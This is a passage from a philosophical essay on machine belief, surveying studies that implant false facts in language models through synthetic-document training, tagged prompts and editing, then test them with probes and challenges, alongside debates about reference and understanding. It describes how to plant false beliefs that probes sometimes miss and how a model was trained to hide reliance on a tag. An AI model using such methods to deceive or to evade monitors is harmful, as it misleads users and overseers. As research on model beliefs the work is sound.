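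Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tried to implant 24 false facts in the larger Llama model, one at a time. One was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. The facts ranged from plausible news to blatant errors, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law. The researchers compared three methods:

- prompting: they wrote 20 persuasive prompts for each fact and used the one that worked best;
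- direct editing: they altered the connections in the network that seemed to store the original fact;
- training on synthetic documents: a language model wrote articles, textbook passages and other documents set in a world where the false fact was true, and the researchers trained Llama on 40,000 of these mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

They then measured how deep the belief went. They tested whether the model used the fact when reasoning about distantly related topics by asking it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. To see whether the belief survived a challenge, they told the model that its training had included something false, asked it to criticise a text that stated the fact, and had another model argue against it over four turns. Finally, they used probes to check whether the model represented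 the fact in the same way as true facts it had learned.

| Method | Used in distant reasoning | Survives challenge | Looks like a known truth inside the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Usually | Often not | To ordinary probes, but not to stricter ones |
| Direct editing | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely |
| Synthetic documents | Usually | Usually, except for blatant errors | To ordinary probes usually, to stricter ones only if very plausible |

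The stricter probes tested whether any single direction could separate the implanted falsehoods from true statements. They failed to detect the falsehoods about events after the model's original training data ended, and three of the five about slightly earlier events. They detected most of the others. Slocum and colleagues point out that detecting a falsehood doesn't prove the model disbelieved it, because the synthetic documents contained unusually many words expressing surprise, and the probes may have picked up traces of this.

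A model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it, so it is hard to say whether the model believed the law. The cake belief is a better example, because it affected code, safety advice and a budget, none of which mentioned the usual baking temperature. Stich argued that a stored rule of grammar isn't a belief, because it leads to so few conclusions, but that objection doesn't apply to the cake belief.

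Other researchers have had more trouble implanting beliefs. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) reports that in early experiments, models stated the implanted belief when asked directly but often failed to use it in other tasks. The researchers changed the training to make the belief more readily available. A model can therefore say something without acting on it, as Smithies's academic did.

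Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to make one model believe any fact that appears inside a special tag in its prompt. They trained it on documents about thousands of false facts, each document preceded by its tagged fact. They tested it on new facts and counted how often it relied on a fact without mentioning the tag. On simple questions, this rate rose from 9% before training to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. The model gave up these beliefs more readily under pressure than a model trained on documents about the single fact being tested.

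The researchers also translated the model's activations into words and checked for terms such as "false" and "mistaken". These terms were about as rare for false facts in the tag as for true ones, which suggests that the model wasn't privately rejecting the false ones. In another experiment, they rewarded the model for not mentioning the tag. They acknowledged that this makes their behavioural tests harder to trust, because they were training the model to pass something similar to those tests. Unlike a person's beliefs, the model's beliefs also depend on a line of text that anyone can delete.

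### One degree of belief behind many answers

In 2024 Herrmann and Levinstein doubted that anyone could find stable beliefs in language models from behaviour alone. Smolin and Wilder (2026) made this look more feasible in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: patients who might have kidney disease, players who might be the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and experiments whose results the model had to predict. For each case they asked for 16 outputs, including a probability, a rating and various decisions. They tested whether a single number z, the model's supposed degree of belief, could account for all 16.

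Some of the decisions were the same problem in different words. Suppose that a bet gains r points if the patient has the disease and loses one point otherwise. A model that wants points, and believes to degree z that the patient is ill, expects to gain

rz − (1 − z),

which is positive when z is greater than 1/(r + 1). With r = 2, it should accept the bet if z is above one third. It should use the same threshold if told to test any patient whose risk is above one third, or if told that missing a case is twice as bad as a false alarm.

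For the most capable models, Smolin and Wilder could infer z from some outputs and predict the rest well. Their predictions put 80% to 95% of pairs of cases in the right order. Asking one of the best models for a probability was nearly as good as inferring z from all its other answers. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra followed the instructed thresholds closely however the researchers worded the decision. Weaker models were much less predictable and often needed a higher probability to act when the choice was a bet.

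Describing a language model in terms of beliefs is more useful than describing the sheep agent that way, because "it believes that three sheep are out" was no simpler than the agent's rule. For the language model, researchers can summarise 16 answers with a single number and use it to predict responses to wordings, and even subjects, that they hadn't used to fit their formula. On Dennett's intentional stance, this is strong evidence of belief. It doesn't show that the model's probabilities are exactly consistent with one another. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that models' probabilities rarely are, but that they generally need only modest adjustments to become so.

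The results also raise the question of whether a belief belongs to the model or to a single conversation. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case several times, then asked for several probabilities after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers to a case depended on which piece of reasoning came before them. So beliefs about the same patient can differ between two conversations with the same model. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues more broadly that models' beliefs depend far more on context than those of people or animals do, and that models readily treat a description of a situation as an invitation to play a role. People also change their minds as they think, but they usually carry the result into the next conversation, which a model can't do without some form of memory.

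### Four positions on machine belief

Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that language models represent the world according to all the main theories they consider, including ones based on information, causes, structure and selection. But they think belief also requires stable dispositions to act, and they found the evidence for these dispositions suggestive but inconclusive. Smolin and Wilder's results supply some of the missing evidence by connecting what strong models report with what those models decide. A critic can reply that the models were answering one-off questions about what to do, and weren't pursuing anything.

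Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever claim much more. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) quotes their "Whole Hog Thesis", that ChatGPT is "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent" on a par with humans. On their view it can know, believe, desire and wonder. They argue that we make sense of chatbots by attributing many attitudes and abilities to them together, as we do with people. The best reply is that people easily attribute minds to anything that talks, so finding these attributions natural is weak evidence for them. Cappelen and Dever could answer that their critics are biased too, since they think philosophers' theories of mind are too closely modelled on humans. Predictions such as Smolin and Wilder's offer a better test than either side's intuitions. So far they support attributing degrees of belief, but not the full range of human attitudes and abilities.

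In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, David Chalmers (2025) is more concerned with finding out what attitudes models have than with settling whether they have minds. He proposes "thought logging", which would use a full description of an AI system's workings, perhaps with facts about its surroundings, to list the system's beliefs, desires and similar attitudes over time. He is open to including attitudes that differ from human ones.

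The sheep agent shows why it is difficult to log what a system represents or believes, even when we understand the system completely. Anyone can log that n was 3 at dusk, but to log "it represents that three sheep are out", we need a theory on which n is about sheep rather than noses or passings. We need a further theory to replace "represents" with "believes". Chalmers could answer that a partial log would still be useful, and that trying to build one would show which theories work. For example, readings of a model's activations that predict its mistakes could be valuable before anyone agrees on exactly how to phrase their content.

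Sceptics such as Emily Bender and Murray Shanahan argue that a language model only predicts the next token, so it doesn't really know anything. Bender and colleagues have called such models "stochastic parrots". Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this argument confuses what a process rewards with how its products earn that reward. Evolution rewarded our ancestors only for having descendants, but true beliefs often helped them do that. Similarly, a model that has to continue a physics textbook may do better if it represents some physics.

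Training a model to predict answers can produce more than memorised answers, though a sceptic can suggest that models just memorise text and apply shallow rules to it. Some models do this at first. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a small network that learned to add numbers that wrap round, as hours do on a clock. At first it memorised its examples, so it got all of them right but few new ones. With more training, it developed a general method of placing the numbers on a circle and adding them there. It then discarded what it had memorised. This example doesn't show that every answer from a large model comes from such a method.

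The sceptics' strongest evidence is now that models' apparent beliefs are unstable, and appeals to evolution don't explain this away. The instability is stronger evidence against the claim that a model has one settled set of beliefs, as a person does, than against the claim that it believes, during a conversation, that a patient is probably ill.

### How a text-trained model could refer to sheep

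Even if a model has states that work like beliefs, they may not be about anything outside the text. Bender and Alexander Koller imagine a brilliant octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands. It learns the patterns in the islanders' messages so well that it can imitate one of them. Then an islander describes a new invention, a catapult. Bender and Koller argue that the octopus can't understand the message, because it has never had access to what the words are about. The man in Searle's Chinese room has a similar problem, though unlike the octopus he was given rules and didn't have to find the patterns himself.

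Goldstein and Levinstein think it is unclear what the octopus can represent. They suggest that a clever enough octopus could form hypotheses about what produces the messages, just as scientists form hypotheses about things too small to see. They admit there is little direct evidence that language models do this. They also point out that text about cats is partly caused by cats, so a causal chain runs from cats, through writers, to the model.

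Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) defend a view of this sort in *The Vector Grounding Problem*. According to *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023), they hold that a model trained only on text can refer to things in the world because of its causal and historical relations to them. They especially emphasize later training with human feedback, though they think some models can refer in limited domains without it. Feedback gives a model another connection to the world, because a person who knows sheep can reject a fluent but false answer about them. The training can therefore reward agreement with the facts about sheep, and not only with other texts.

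Coelho Mollo and Millière don't claim that this amounts to understanding. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* discusses why reference matters without understanding. One answer is that reference makes error possible. Someone who has only overheard the word "quark" understands almost nothing about quarks, but can still wonder whether they are heavy and be wrong about them. Likewise, if a model's states refer to sheep, its false claims about sheep are mistakes about sheep, however little it understands.

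Text can also convey how things are related. Goldstein and Levinstein discuss an experiment in which researchers gave GPT-3, an early model trained only on text, a few examples that matched words for reds with the numbers computers use for colours. The model could then match words for blues with the right numbers. It had evidently learned from text how colours are related, and the examples let it connect these relations to the numbers. But structure alone can't determine what a state is about, as Goldstein and Levinstein acknowledge, because different sets of things can have the same structure.

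The sheep agent has close contact with its subject but, without upgrades, can infer almost nothing. When a sheep leaves the fold, it pushes the gate and n changes at once. A text-only language model has most of its contact with sheep through what people have written, and nothing in it changes when a sheep leaves until somebody tells it. But given the number of sheep that are out, a capable model can infer a great deal, including the kinds of conclusion that the sheep agent could draw only after several upgrades.

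### Adding a camera and something to do

Many models now accept images as well as text. Goldstein and Levinstein describe models that represent a picture of a cat and the word "cat" in a shared space, so that what the model learns from one can inform the other. They argue that the objection about sensory contact is therefore fragile, since it would apply only to models without such input. A photograph gives a model a more direct link to a sheep than a description does, because no writer has to decide what to say. But an old photograph doesn't show whether the sheep has since wandered off, so the model would need a live camera to have the kind of contact that the gate provides.

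*AI Wellbeing* (2025) considers language agents, which use a language model to act and keep a record, in sentences, of what they take to be true and what they plan to do. It argues that they have beliefs and desires on Fodor's theory and several others, because these sentences combine to produce actions much as beliefs and desires do. It concedes that functionalists who think the details of human psychology determine what counts as a belief may disagree, because language agents are built very differently from humans.

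Another worry is that a file labelled "beliefs" may not contain beliefs, just as a counter labelled "sheep" may not count sheep. We can test whether the agent relies on the file by changing "the north gate is open" to "the north gate is shut". If the agent then takes another route, changes its estimate of the journey and warns the shepherd, the sentence plays much of the role of a belief.

A language model with access to the gate's records and a camera in the fold could discover that its count is wrong by comparing the two. The sheep agent could do the same with a second sensor, but it would need a special rule for the comparison. If the model can't save its conclusion, a new conversation the next evening will start from the same faulty records, and the model will have to find the mistake again.
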